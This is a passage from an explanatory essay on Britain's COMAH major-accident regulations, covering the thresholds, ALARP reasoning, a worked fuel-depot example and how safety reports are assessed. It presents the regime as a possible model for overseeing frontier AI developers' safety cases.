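# The COMAH safety report regime and its use as a model for regulating frontier AI developers

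## Major-accident regulation in Great Britain: the background

The *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) apply to sites in Great Britain, such as oil refineries, chemical works and explosives stores, that keep large quantities of dangerous substances. The regulations set two thresholds for each substance. An operator whose stock reaches the lower threshold must notify the regulator, write a prevention policy, and take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and to limit the harm from any that occur. An operator whose stock reaches the higher threshold runs an "upper-tier establishment" and must also submit a safety report showing that it has identified its major-accident hazards and taken the necessary measures. The regulator, called the competent authority, must examine the report and tell the operator its conclusions. It does not grant a licence, but it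 must prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient.

COMAH lets a company run a refinery without a licence, even though a contractor in Great Britain needs one to strip asbestos out of a school. COMAH is therefore a long-running example of how a regulator can supervise a catastrophic hazard closely without licensing it.

Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they promise to take. Some have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. So far developers have produced these documents faster than governments have made law about them. A government that wants to rely on them has to decide whether a developer may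 simply file a document, must send it to a regulator and wait for a reply, or must wait for the regulator's agreement before going ahead. COMAH has taken the second approach for new chemical sites since 1999, long enough to provide a record of how it works.

### The general duty and goal-setting law

British safety law is based on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires every employer to protect its employees' health, safety and welfare while they work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 adds a similar duty towards other people the business may put at risk, such as a factory's neighbours. These are called general duties. They require a business to achieve safety but not to get permission before it starts operating, and inspectors enforce them through visits, notices and prosecution. A bakery, for example, can open without asking the Health and Safety Executive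 (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. If an inspector later finds a dough mixer with no guard, she can order the owner to stop using it, and a court can convict the owner even if nobody has been hurt.

Lawyers and regulators call such law goal-setting. It sets the result a business must achieve and lets the business choose the method, whereas a prescriptive rule also sets the method, for example by specifying the height of a handrail. Britton, an HSE official, called COMAH goal-setting in *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports*, written in about 1998 when the first COMAH regulations were still in draft. He concluded that operators would therefore have a duty to take "all measures necessary" to prevent a major accident.

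A good argument for goal-setting is that the engineers who run a plant usually know it better than the officials who would write its rules, and that rules go out of date. The drawback is that neither side can look up whether the operator has complied, so someone has to judge. This takes a minute for a dough mixer, but it is hard for a plant that holds several hundred tonnes of flammable liquid and has never had a serious accident, because an inspector can learn little from a clean record about an event that might happen once in ten thousand years. Most of what COMAH adds to the general duty is a set of procedures for making that judgement before an accident happens.

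The usual standard for the judgement is ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of a further measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. English courts have read "reasonably practicable" this way since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, a case about a miner's death underground.

Invented figures show how the ALARP test differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose an overflowing tank would do £50 million of harm, counting deaths and injuries, and the chance of an overflow is one in 1,000 a year. The expected loss is £50,000 a year, so an alarm that halved the chance would be worth £25,000 a year. If the alarm cost £40,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it, since £40,000 is more than £25,000 without being grossly more. A concrete vault at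 £2 million a year would fail both tests. The 1974 Act sets no fixed ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, so cases between these two are open to dispute.

COMAH's phrase "all measures necessary" sounds stricter than ALARP because it omits "reasonably practicable". Britton remarked that the phrase had no precedent in British safety legislation. HSE took it to mean that operators should first avoid a hazard or reduce it at source, for instance by using a less harmful substance, and then apply ALARP to the remaining risk to people. HSE's guidance page for operators, *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, gives the same interpretation. It explains that the regulations require measures to limit the consequences of accidents as well as to prevent them, which implies that some risk will always remain, so enforcement has to be proportionate. For risks to the environment,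 HSE's standard is the best available technology. HSE's reasoning is reasonable, but it means that "all measures necessary" requires less than a newcomer would expect.

### Licences, acceptance and safety cases

Before starting some activities, an operator must do more than meet a general duty. HSE calls the regimes that govern these activities permissioning regimes, and its *Permissioning and licensing* defines them as those that require the operator to have HSE's consent, a licence, or HSE's acceptance of a safety case.

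A licence is an authorisation without which an activity is unlawful. For example, HSE issues licences for making and storing explosives. A firm that needs one and makes fireworks without it breaks the law, however careful it is.

A safety case is an argument supported by evidence. The owner of an offshore platform might claim that its crew would survive a gas fire, and support the claim with the fire rating of the wall around the living quarters, calculations of how long the fire could burn, and records of evacuation drills. Each piece of evidence supports a step in the argument, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that fails. The claim holds only for the stated context. If the owner doubles the number of people on board, the records of earlier drills become much weaker evidence.

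Acceptance is a regulator's positive decision that a safety case is adequate. Offshore installations need it before they may operate. According to its business plan for 2025 to 2026, HSE regulates more than 340 offshore installations and onshore pipeline networks against their accepted safety cases.

The COMAH safety report belongs to the same family of documents as the offshore safety case, and HSE describes the two side by side, but their legal effects differ. Britton states that a site's continued operation does not depend on the competent authority's acceptance of the COMAH report. The regulations do contain a hold point, a stage that an operator may not pass until a stated event has occurred. The operator of a new upper-tier site may not start construction, or later start operation, until it has received the authority's conclusions on the relevant report, though those conclusions are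 not an approval.

Unlike COMAH, the offshore regime depends on the regulator accepting the safety case. This difference is not left over from different periods, since Great Britain renewed both regimes within seven weeks in 2015. COMAH 2015 came into force on 1 June, and the current offshore safety case regulations followed on 19 July, according to Oil and Gas UK's *Control of Major Accidents*.

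COMAH does not require a licence, but a chemical company still needs other permissions. Planning law deals with the location of a major-hazard site, mainly through a separate permission called hazardous substances consent, according to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023). Chemical works and refineries are also among the industries that the Environment Agency regulates through environmental permits. COMAH is therefore an example of regulating major-accident safety on a site without a licence, but not proof that a dangerous industry can do without permissions.

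### From Flixborough to COMAH

On 1 June 1974, a temporary pipe failed at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in Lincolnshire. The company had installed it to bridge the gap left by a reactor removed for repair. Cyclohexane, a flammable liquid used in making nylon, escaped as a vapour cloud and exploded, killing 28 people and destroying the plant. Many more people would have been at work if it had not been a Saturday. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act was already before Parliament and became law eight weeks later, but it placed a general duty on every employer and did not single out the few sites where one failure could kill dozens. The government appointed an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards to consider what else those sites needed.

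Two years later, on 10 July 1976, a chemical plant north of Milan released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic and persistent compound, over the town of Seveso. The authorities evacuated several hundred residents. Unlike Flixborough, which had mainly killed workers on the site, the release harmed people and land outside the plant. The European Community responded in 1982 with the Seveso Directive, which required member states to control major industrial hazards.

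By then HSE was keeping its own list. In October 1981 a minister told the House of Commons that it contained 497 sites, but refused to say how many were in each of England, Wales and Scotland, "for reasons of confidentiality" (Hansard, 1981).

The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH) brought the first Seveso directive into British law. They introduced safety reports for the most hazardous sites, then called "top-tier". By March 1987 HSE knew of 276 such sites and of emergency plans for 173 of them, though local authorities had no duty to tell HSE when they finished a plan (Hansard, 1987). The count had reached 289 by the end of 1991. When a minister gave that figure to the Commons, the MP Tony Lloyd replied that HSE had been "incredibly dilatory" in assessing the risk at those places (Hansard, 1992), a complaint that can be made against any regime that relies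 on the regulator reading reports.

A second directive, Seveso II, followed in December 1996, and Great Britain implemented it through the first COMAH regulations in April 1999. Britton described several practical changes. Under CIMAH an operator wrote one report for each hazardous installation, so a large works might have several, but COMAH required a report on the whole establishment, including its management. COMAH also covered chemical hazards at licensed nuclear sites and certain explosives sites, which CIMAH had left out. Many timber-treatment yards no longer needed a report.

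The more important change was to the report's purpose. Thomas (2003), in *COMAH Safety Report Regime*, another paper from inside HSE, called COMAH the more rigorous regime because operators now had to demonstrate that they had taken all necessary measures. Under a general duty alone, an inspector has to find the fault, whereas under COMAH the operator of a top-tier site had to make a written case for its own safety to a regulator that was free to find it unconvincing. Regulation 5 of the 2015 regulations still requires every operator both to take all measures necessary and to demonstrate to the competent authority that it has done so.

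Seveso III, a directive of 2012, led to the present regulations, which replaced those of 1999 in 2015. The directive's main purpose was to match the list of dangerous substances to a new European system for classifying chemicals. HSE also changed "top tier" to "upper tier", the directive's term, according to its *FAQs by Regulation*. The 2015 regulations also require basic public information about every COMAH site, and the competent authority set up an online database for it. Site details are no longer secret, as they were in 1981. In June 2025, for example, a minister answered a question about Cambridgeshire by listing the county's COMAH sites with their addresses and tiers, and Parallel Parliament's *Health and Safety* reproduces the list.

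The United Kingdom has since left the European Union, but COMAH remains in force.

### The competent authority and the sites

The competent authority for each site is a partnership between a safety regulator and an environment agency. The safety regulator is HSE at most sites and the Office for Nuclear Regulation at nuclear sites. The environment agency depends on the country: the Environment Agency covers England, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency covers Scotland, and Natural Resources Wales covers Wales. The safety regulator normally leads on the safety of people and the environment agency on pollution. One official, the COMAH intervention manager, takes the operational lead at each site and normally sends the operator the partners' agreed position.

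Joint regulation slows decisions. Under the 2023 memorandum, if the partners disagree about a matter at a site, they place no related requirement on the operator until they resolve it, unless one of them sees a significant or imminent danger to people or the environment. They escalate unresolved disputes through the management of both bodies. HSE and its partners charge each operator the full cost of the time they spend on its site.

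The latest official total for Great Britain is 884 COMAH sites, across both tiers, at the end of March 2017. It comes from the *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) Performance Report 2016/17* by the COMAH Strategic Forum, a joint body of industry and regulators. The Environment Agency (2025) counted 680 sites in England and treated 470 of them as priorities for its own work in 2024. HSE's business plan gives a larger figure of over 1,600 "major hazard installations", but that evidently covers more than COMAH sites.

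Britton estimated that there were about 350 upper-tier sites in England, Wales and Scotland. His estimate predates both sets of COMAH regulations, so it is not a current count. If the number had stayed near 350, upper-tier sites would have made up roughly two fifths of the 2017 total, but that proportion is only a guess.

The sites have little in common beyond their stock of dangerous substances. In a 2013 review of how regulators enforced COMAH in the chemicals industry, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills (BIS) listed refineries, gas storage, water treatment works, fireworks stores and parts of the Scotch whisky trade. Chemical manufacture and storage accounted for only about a quarter of operators. The Cambridgeshire list includes a lower-tier plant that makes biogas from organic waste. A single set of engineering rules for a whisky warehouse and an oil refinery would be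 hard to write, but the law can require both operators to explain what could go badly wrong at their sites and what they have done about it.

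## What a safety report must demonstrate

### Which sites have to write one

Schedule 1 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* sets the thresholds that decide whether a site needs a safety report. It has two lists, one of broad categories, such as flammable gases, and one of 48 named substances. If a substance is covered by both, the operator uses the threshold for the named substance.

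The upper thresholds range from 50,000 tonnes for ordinary flammable liquids down to one kilogram for dioxins. The threshold is 25 tonnes for chlorine and 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India in 1984. The 50,000-tonne threshold for a flammable liquid drops to 50 tonnes if the site keeps the liquid above its boiling point, because a leak would then flash into vapour and could form an explosive cloud. The cyclohexane at Flixborough was kept above its boiling point.

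An operator has to count the largest quantity of a dangerous substance that is present or likely to be present at any one time, rather than the average stock level. The count also includes substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control, such as the dioxin released near Seveso, which was a by-product of a runaway reaction.

A site can reach the upper tier without reaching any single threshold. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds the fractions:

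q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity of a substance on site and Q is its upper threshold. If the sum is 1 or more, the site is upper tier. The same sum with the lower thresholds shows whether a site comes under COMAH at all.

Take an invented fuel depot that stores petrol and liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), the propane or butane sold in cylinders.

| Substance | Quantity on site | Upper threshold | Fraction |
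| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LPG | 120 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 0.60 |
| Petrol | 12,000 tonnes | 25,000 tonnes | 0.48 |
| Sum | | | 1.08 |

The depot is below the upper threshold for each fuel, but the fractions of those thresholds add up to more than 1, so it needs a safety report.

Operators do this sum separately for health hazards, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and environmental hazards, each time including only the substances that pose that kind of hazard. LPG and petrol go into the physical sum together because both are flammable. If the depot held 120 tonnes of liquefied hydrogen chloride instead of the petrol, that would be 0.48 of the 250-tonne threshold, the same fraction as before. But hydrogen chloride is toxic and does not burn, so it and the LPG would go into different sums, and the depot would stay in the lower tier.

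Operators also ignore a substance if they hold no more than 2% of its threshold (for LPG at the upper tier, 2% is four tonnes) and keep it where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

The thresholds give operators a reason to store less. If the depot cut its LPG to 100 tonnes, the sum would fall to 0.98 and it would no longer need a report. That could make the site safer, since there would be less gas to burn, but it could also just move the danger elsewhere. In *Lessons Learned About Preparing COMAH Safety Reports*, Britton (2003) gave the example of a site that stores less by taking "just-in-time" deliveries from road tankers, and wrote that the operator must take account of the added risk to people along the route, as far as the operator can control it.

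All of these rules measure hazard, which the regulations define as the intrinsic property of a substance or situation with the potential to cause damage. They define risk separately, as the likelihood of a specific effect. A depot is therefore in the same tier whether it is in open country or beside a school, and whether it is run well or badly. Schedule 1 only identifies the sites where risk is worth assessing in detail, and the operator must then provide that assessment in the safety report.

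### The five purposes and the contents

Regulation 8 gives a safety report five purposes:

- to demonstrate that the operator has put into effect a major accident prevention policy and a safety management system for carrying it out;
- to demonstrate that the operator has identified the site's major-accident hazards and possible accident scenarios, and has taken the necessary measures to prevent such accidents and limit their consequences;
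- to demonstrate that the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the relevant plant are adequately safe and reliable;
- to demonstrate that the operator has prepared an internal emergency plan, with enough information for an external plan to follow from it;
- to give the competent authority enough information for decisions about new activities or developments around the site.

A major accident here means an event, such as a large emission, fire or explosion, that results from uncontrolled developments in the running of the site, involves a dangerous substance and seriously endangers people or the environment. The safety report need not discuss an accident such as a forklift truck crushing a worker at the depot, which falls under the general duty.

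According to HSE, the prevention policy is usually a short document that sets out what the operator wants to achieve. The management system behind it is much larger, covering training, operating procedures, emergency planning, audit and the control of changes to the plant. The temporary pipe at Flixborough illustrates why officials want to see paperwork about the control of changes.

Unlike the rest of the report, the siting information is used to decide what can be built near the depot. If a developer wants to build houses there, the people deciding need to know how far a fire or explosion could reach. The operator is in the best position to work that out, and regulation 8 requires it to share the answer.

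Schedule 3 sets the minimum contents of a safety report. According to HSE's summary, the report must describe the site, its surroundings (including weather, geology and water) and its processes, and include an inventory of the dangerous substances. It must describe the possible major accidents in detail, giving the probability of each or the conditions under which it might occur, and the events inside or outside the plant that might trigger it. It must cover the measures that prevent accidents and those that limit the harm, such as relief systems and fire-fighting equipment. It must also identify neighbouring sites that could cause an accident or make one worse through what the regulations call domino effects, such as a fire at one site starting another next door.

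The operator must also name the organisations that helped to prepare the report, which matters because operators often hire consultants for the work. In *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (2018), Rushton and Finch, both consultants, described a report that went only to the company's safety manager and the control room. They asked how the people in charge of the company had come to know of its contents and agree to them. An authority can read a report closely and still learn little about how a site runs if the directors have never read it.

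### Taking all measures necessary

The report is based on the operator's duty under regulation 5 to take all measures necessary. HSE interprets this as putting inherent safety first, then reducing the remaining risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Inherent safety means removing or shrinking a hazard instead of guarding against it. If the depot stopped selling LPG and removed its storage vessels, it would no longer rely on a gas detector to catch a leak.

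Britton wrote in 1998 that inherent safety was economically more viable for new installations, so assessors would look for it particularly in reports that operators submit before construction. HSE did not intend to require major changes at existing sites to achieve it. The authority can therefore accept a design at an old refinery that it might question at a new site.

Rushton and Finch report that HSE applies the same tests to "all measures necessary", to "so far as is reasonably practicable" in the 1974 Act, and to ALARP. Employers have had to control risk to this standard since 1974 and, except in very small businesses, to document that control since 1999. Rushton and Finch therefore conclude that COMAH adds little, because the only new requirement is to present the reasoning to the authority.

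They are probably right about the standard, but they underrate the importance of having to present the assessment. A risk assessment for internal use can rely on what everyone at the site already knows, and nobody may notice the gaps. Britton wrote in a 2003 paper, after the first full round of COMAH reports had arrived, that too many operators described what they did and asserted that it was enough, without connecting it to the accidents that could happen. Those operators had presumably not written down a sound argument for their own use, because they could have copied it into their reports.

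Most of the argument in a typical report concerns good practice, meaning the codes and standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law when an operator applies them properly to a relevant case. Bodies such as the British Standards Institution and the American Petroleum Institute publish many of them. The COMAH Competent Authority's *All Measures Necessary* (2016), which guides inspectors on environmental risks, quotes HSE's instruction that operators should adopt relevant good practice as a minimum and then ask what more they could do. Where a code fully covers a hazard, the operator does not have to justify the costs of following it again, because the people who wrote it have already weighed them.

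What counts as good practice can also change. If some operators reach a higher standard, inspectors may ask others in the same business whether that standard has become good practice, though the guidance says that the best available controls do not automatically become required. If an operator shows that upgrading an old plant to the current code is not reasonably practicable, the authority expects it to look for other ways to reduce the risk.

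Operators have to prove more for themselves when their industry has little experience with a hazard, because codes are less help with a new process. They must first look for good practice in comparable circumstances, such as a similar process elsewhere, and adapt it. If nothing suitable exists, they must argue from first principles and give the authority a thorough justification.

### What "demonstrate" means

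Before the first COMAH reports arrived, HSE had to decide whether "demonstrate" meant to prove something or merely to show it. Four companies wrote trial reports in 1998, and these made clear that operators needed more guidance on what a demonstration involved. Britton's paper of that year explained that HSE took the word to mean "show" or "make the case", not "prove beyond doubt". Assessors would apply professional judgement to prima facie information, which is evidence that is good enough on its face unless something contradicts it, rather than examine everything exhaustively. A later HSE page, *COMAH Safety reports*, also lists prima facie evidence among the principles of assessment.

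The weaker reading of "demonstrate" is sensible because no operator can prove beyond doubt that a tank will not explode. But an operator can still show which failures would have to happen together, what safeguards would prevent each one, and why it expects those safeguards to work. A well-written report can be persuasive even if the equipment it describes is rusting, so the authority has to inspect the site as well as read the report.

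The operator faces a harder test in court. If it is prosecuted for failing to do what is practicable or reasonably practicable, section 40 of the 1974 Act makes it prove that doing more was not practicable, or not reasonably practicable. Rushton and Finch describe COMAH as asking operators to "get their defence in first". Regulation 5 does not use the words "practicable" or "reasonably practicable", but they treat the demonstration it requires as preparation for such a defence because HSE applies the same tests to both.

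A case still has to be an argument, and Britton's 2003 paper describes where operators went wrong. Some did not link their accident scenarios to the measures meant to deal with them, and others did not explain why they had taken no further measures. Others cited a company standard without saying what it covered or why it was relevant. The operator of an LPG depot might write, for example, that it "maintains all hoses in accordance with company procedures". An assessor could not tell from this what the procedures require or which accidents they help prevent. A useful version would say that a burst hose during a delivery is one of the most likely ways to lose a large amount of LPG, that staff pressure-test each hose every year and scrap it after a fixed period, and that a valve stops the flow if a hose breaks. The first criterion in HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (technical aspects)*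 is a clear link between measures and hazards. Britton suggested a table that pairs each hazard with its measures.

Operators were also reluctant to estimate how many people each accident might kill or injure, because the figures would go on a public register. Britton insisted on the estimates. Without them, nobody can compare the benefit of a safety measure with its cost.

The authority does not expect every report to be equally deep. Britton wrote in 1998 that a small fertiliser store and a multi-million-pound refinery must make the same demonstrations, but that it would be unreasonable for their reports to look the same. The depth depends on the hazard, and particularly on whether the process is unusual, complex or outside existing standards. The size of the company does not justify a thin argument. An operator can analyse a representative set of scenarios rather than every conceivable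 accident, and give the most serious ones the most attention. The authority has written separate assessment guides for some common types of site, and HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* lists guides for chlorine, LPG, explosives and whisky warehouses, among others.

### One accident worked through

The depot can serve again to show how a single scenario becomes an ALARP argument. All the figures here are invented.

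The hazard is the LPG in the depot's storage vessels. A hose could burst while a road tanker is delivering, letting gas escape and catch fire. If the flame heated a vessel until the metal weakened, the vessel would rupture and the LPG would burn in a fireball. Accidents of this type happened at Feyzin in France in 1966 and in Mexico City in 1984, and HSE includes both in its case studies. The operator estimates that a fireball at the depot would kill 20 people.

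To estimate the frequency, the operator follows the chain of events:

- A hose bursts once in 100 years.
- The emergency valve fails to stop the leak on one occasion in five.
- The gas catches fire half the time.
- The water sprays fail to keep the vessel cool in one fire in ten.

Multiplying these gives 1/100 × 1/5 × 1/2 × 1/10, or one fireball in 10,000 years. Without the existing measures, which are the valve and the sprays, the figure would be one in 200 years.

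The operator now has to answer the two questions that Britton set in 2003: "What more can I do? Why am I not doing it?" One possibility is to cover the vessels with a mound of earth so that flames cannot reach them. Suppose this would cut the frequency from one in 10,000 a year to one in 100,000, and that the depot will run for another 20 years. The expected number of deaths avoided is:

20 deaths × (0.0001 − 0.00001) a year × 20 years = 0.036

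To compare this with a cost, the operator needs a money value for preventing a death. This example assumes £2 million, a round figure roughly in line with what British government departments have used to appraise road safety. The benefit is then 0.036 × £2 million, or £72,000, ignoring injuries, property damage and any discounting of future years.

To apply the gross-disproportion test, the operator multiplies this benefit by a disproportion factor. With a factor of 10, it should be willing to spend up to £720,000, so a mound costing £500,000 would be necessary and one costing £1.5 million would not. With a factor of 3, the limit would be £216,000, and the operator could refuse both. The competent authority's 2016 guidance shows typical factors on a diagram of how tolerable different levels of risk are, but someone still has to choose a factor and justify it.

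The frequency is at least as open to doubt as the factor. Multiplying the chances together assumes that the valve and the sprays fail independently. If both need the same electricity supply, and it is down on one in 20 of the occasions when they are needed, they fail together at least one time in 20, rather than the one in 50 used in the original sum. The fireball is then expected at least once in 4,000 years. If the mound still reduces that to once in 100,000 years, it avoids at least 0.096 expected deaths, worth £192,000. With a factor of 10, the spending limit rises to £1.92 million, so the £1.5 million mound becomes necessary. Engineers call this kind of joint failure a common mode failure, and the 2016 guidance lists overlooking it among the common mistakes in assessing risk.

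A cheaper solution in that case would be to give the sprays their own power supply. This is a good reason for an assessor to care more about the chain of events than about the final figure. Two honest analysts could easily disagree tenfold about the frequency of a fireball, but they could still agree that one power cut should not disable both defences.

The benefit is also uncomfortably small. The operator has identified an accident that would kill 20 people, and the basic calculation values a tenfold reduction in its likelihood at £72,000 over two decades. Multiplying deaths by probability nearly always puts a low value on reducing the risk of rare disasters. The rule about good practice is therefore important, because inspectors start by expecting an operator to follow recognised codes regardless of its own risk estimates. If a relevant code already called for a mound, the operator could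 not expect to avoid building one just by presenting this calculation.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

HSE also asks whether a risk is too high to accept at all. Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants writing in 2018, describe the usual scheme, in which a risk is unacceptable, broadly acceptable, or in a middle region where it is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

Analysts measure the risk to a single person as that person's yearly chance of being killed. For accidents that could kill many people, they use societal risk, which they plot on an FN curve, a graph of the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Under the benchmark in HSE's general account of how it makes decisions, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year.

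An ordinary ALARP calculation would not produce this limit. At a frequency of one in 5,000 a year, an accident that kills 50 people causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, or 0.2 over 20 years. At £2 million a death and a factor of 10, the most an operator would have to spend, even to remove the risk completely, is £4 million. If the cheapest remedy cost £5 million, the site could carry on without it under this calculation. The limit is meant for sites in this position. Above it, the cost of a remedy is not normally a good enough reason to continue operating without one.

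The benchmark applies to a whole industrial activity, not to each scenario separately. Otherwise, an operator could make any site pass by splitting its risks into enough scenarios. Suppose a site has four possible accidents that could each kill at least 50 people, each with a frequency of one in 15,000 a year. Each looks acceptable alone, but their combined frequency is four in 15,000, or one in 3,750, which is above the limit.

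The depot's fireball would kill 20 people, so the benchmark does not directly apply to it. If the tolerable frequency were inversely proportional to the number of deaths, the limit for 20 deaths would be one in 2,000 a year. The fireball's frequency would be within that limit even after the correction for the shared power supply, but the operator would still have to show that the risk was ALARP.

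The benchmark's current status is less clear. HSE has withdrawn two circulars that applied the 2001 document to major-hazard sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* and *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. This did not withdraw the document itself, and the competent authority's 2016 guidance still relied on it. Burnup and Smith found in 2018 that industry widely used it to draw the boundaries between the three regions. The benchmark is therefore still a reasonable reference point, but it has never been a limit in the COMAH regulations, and an operator would be unwise to base a safety report on it alone.

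## Examination of the report and the operator's duty to wait

### From receipt to conclusions

When an operator such as the fuel depot sends in its safety report, the competent authority decides who will read it and how closely. In 1998, Britton described the procedure HSE and the environment agencies had designed for the first COMAH regulations. The authority now uses the 2015 edition of its Safety Report Assessment Manual. According to HSE, that edition improved the procedure but did not change the content assessors look for in a report.

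The authority first appoints an assessment manager, normally the HSE inspector who already deals with the site. She is the operator's main contact during the examination and reads the whole report at least once. She also leads a team formed only for this report. For the depot, the team might include a mechanical engineer to consider the storage vessels and hoses, a risk assessor to check that the operator has identified the right accidents, and someone from the environment agency to consider where the petrol would go if a tank split.

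Her plan for the team contains a "target agenda", which lists the parts of the report that the team will examine in full and the reason for choosing each one. Every target agenda covers the site description, the accident scenarios and the prevention policy. She chooses the other parts according to how hazardous they are and what the authority found in earlier assessments of this site and similar ones. Britton wrote that examining every part of every report in detail was neither possible nor sensible. The team can therefore miss a weak argument in a part outside the agenda, although Britton added that in practice all the assessors had needed to read the full report to understand their own parts.

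The assessors judge the report against published criteria. In 1998 these came in five sets, covering safety management, description, prediction of accidents, technical measures and emergency arrangements. The 2015 manual has nine sets, because it divides the technical criteria among three engineering disciplines and adds separate criteria for human factors and the environment.

Evans's *The Assessment of Technical Aspects of COMAH Safety Reports* describes how HSE tried out the technical criteria on the four trial reports of 1998. The sites that volunteered included an Elf oil terminal at Flotta in Orkney and a BP chemical works in Hull. The main criticism was that the criteria looked like a list of tests that every report had to pass, when an assessor has to decide which ones apply to a site and how much weight to give them. The criteria should make assessments more consistent, but an operator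 cannot predict the result by ticking them off.

Under one of these criteria, a report should show that the electricity, water or air supplies a safety measure depends on are reliable. An assessor applying this to the depot would want to know whether the emergency valve and the water sprays share a power supply. If the report left this out, she would ask the operator. Britton expected assessors to keep asking until they had enough information to reach a conclusion. HSE's examples of useful records for electrical systems include a study of fault currents at a typical switchboard and a list of the people authorised to operate it.

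Assessors normally examine the report without visiting the site. They rely on the report, the documents it refers to, and what the authority already knows from inspections and investigations. If they suspect a serious deficiency in the safety measures, they visit the site to check, and the authority can act on what they find before the examination ends.

At the end, the team holds an outcome meeting to agree its conclusions. It sends the operator a draft, which the operator can discuss with the team before the formal letter arrives. The team's recommendations go into an inspection plan for the next five years, so that inspectors can check whether the site matches the report. If the depot's report says that staff pressure-test every hose each year, an inspector can ask to see the test records. This check has become more important, since HSE's *A guide to the Control of Major Accident Hazards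 Regulations (COMAH) 2015* lists stronger inspection requirements for the authority among the changes made that year.

### What the conclusions mean

The team must decide whether the report contains enough information and makes the demonstrations the regulations require. If a demonstration is missing, Britton expected the authority to serve an improvement notice, a formal order to correct a breach of the law by a set date. If the demonstrations are sound overall but some safety measures have minor faults, the team adds those faults to the inspection plan. If the measures are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit operation.

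The mechanical engineering section of HSE's current manual names two kinds of adverse finding, "potential serious deficiency" and "significant omission". The first relates to the statutory test for prohibition, while the second is evidently something missing from the report. The distinction matters because a poor report can describe a safe plant. If the depot had separate power supplies for the valve and the sprays but the report left them out, the operator could correct the omission by letter. If the report accurately described a shared supply, the fault would be in the plant, and revising the report would not fix it.

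Under the first assessment principle in Britton's paper, the operator keeps the duty to take the necessary measures whatever the authority concludes, and even a letter with no faults listed does not imply that the authority considers the site "safe". This is because the assessors examine only some parts in full, work mostly on paper, and look for prima facie evidence rather than proof. If a fireball killed 20 people a year after a favourable letter, the operator could still be prosecuted, and the letter would be weak evidence in court that it had taken all measures necessary.

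Leaving the duty with the operator also has a practical benefit, because an operator that treated the letter as a certificate would have little reason to look for faults the assessors had missed. The disadvantage is that people living near the depot may hear that the authority has examined the report and reasonably but wrongly assume it has declared the site safe.

### Who has to wait

Regulation 9(7) creates the hold points for new upper-tier sites. The operator must send one report before construction and another before operation, and wait for the conclusions each time. Britton took operation to begin when the operator first uses hazardous substances in the installation. The depot's owner could therefore finish the tanks and test them with water while waiting, but could not bring in petrol.

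The operator may go ahead once it has received the authority's conclusions on the report, whether or not they are favourable, unless the authority has prohibited operation. The drafters could have required a favourable finding, as the offshore regulations do.

Regulation 22 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* supports this reading. Within a reasonable period of receiving a report, the authority must either communicate its conclusions or, if necessary, prohibit operation. The regulation does not provide for the authority to reject the report or withhold its conclusions until the operator improves the plant. HSE's 2015 guide for operators, *Understanding COMAH*, is also consistent with this reading. It explains that the authority must assess every new report before the site begins to operate, but does not make a favourable result a condition of opening.

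The authority could therefore tell an operator by letter that its report had failed to demonstrate adequate safety, and the operator could lawfully open the plant the next day, as long as the faults fell short of a serious deficiency. Opening would be reckless, and the authority could still serve an improvement notice. A prosecutor could also use the letter to show that the operator had known about the problem.

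A draft letter presumably does not end the operator's duty to wait, because the authority may still change its mind. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999*, the older law, made a similar distinction. When a report arrived in parts, the authority gave "provisional conclusions" on each part, and gave its full conclusions only after considering how the different activities on the site affected one another.

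A change in stock can also require an operator to wait, because HSE treats a lower-tier site that becomes upper-tier as a new upper-tier site. Suppose the depot had kept only 100 tonnes of LPG to stay in the lower tier, and the operator now wants to modify the site to hold 120. The operator must send a safety report and receive the conclusions before modifying the site.

The wording may cover more than this, because the regulations also define a site as new if it was built or began operating on or after 1 June 2015. Read literally, the operator of a depot that opened in 2018 would have to wait before any modification that changed its inventory, while the operator of a refinery that opened in 1960 would not. The rule is more likely meant for changes that bring a site into the upper tier, but the text is not explicit.

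An existing upper-tier site keeps running while the authority examines its five-yearly revision. The operator can also make a major change without waiting for the authority's conclusions. Before adding a unit that could significantly affect an old refinery's major-accident hazards, for example, the operator must revise the report and send in the revision, but regulation 9(7) does not require it to wait for a reply. Britton thought the authority would probably take up to six months to examine a report on a new hazardous installation at an existing site. He advised operators to talk to the authority early if they wanted to avoid having to alter the plant afterwards.

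The duty to wait depends mainly on whether the site is new to the upper tier, which is a weakness in the design because a large new unit at an old refinery could easily be more dangerous than a new depot. Britton expected pre-construction and pre-operation reports to be uncommon, since they apply only to new sites. In most cases the authority therefore examines a report about a plant that is already running.

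A site can also enter the upper tier without changing anything, for example when officials reclassify one of its chemicals as more toxic. Its operator then has two years to send a report and can keep operating in the meantime. Closing a working plant until the authority had read the report would be a harsh response to a reclassification, although the hazard is just as real.

### How long the wait can last

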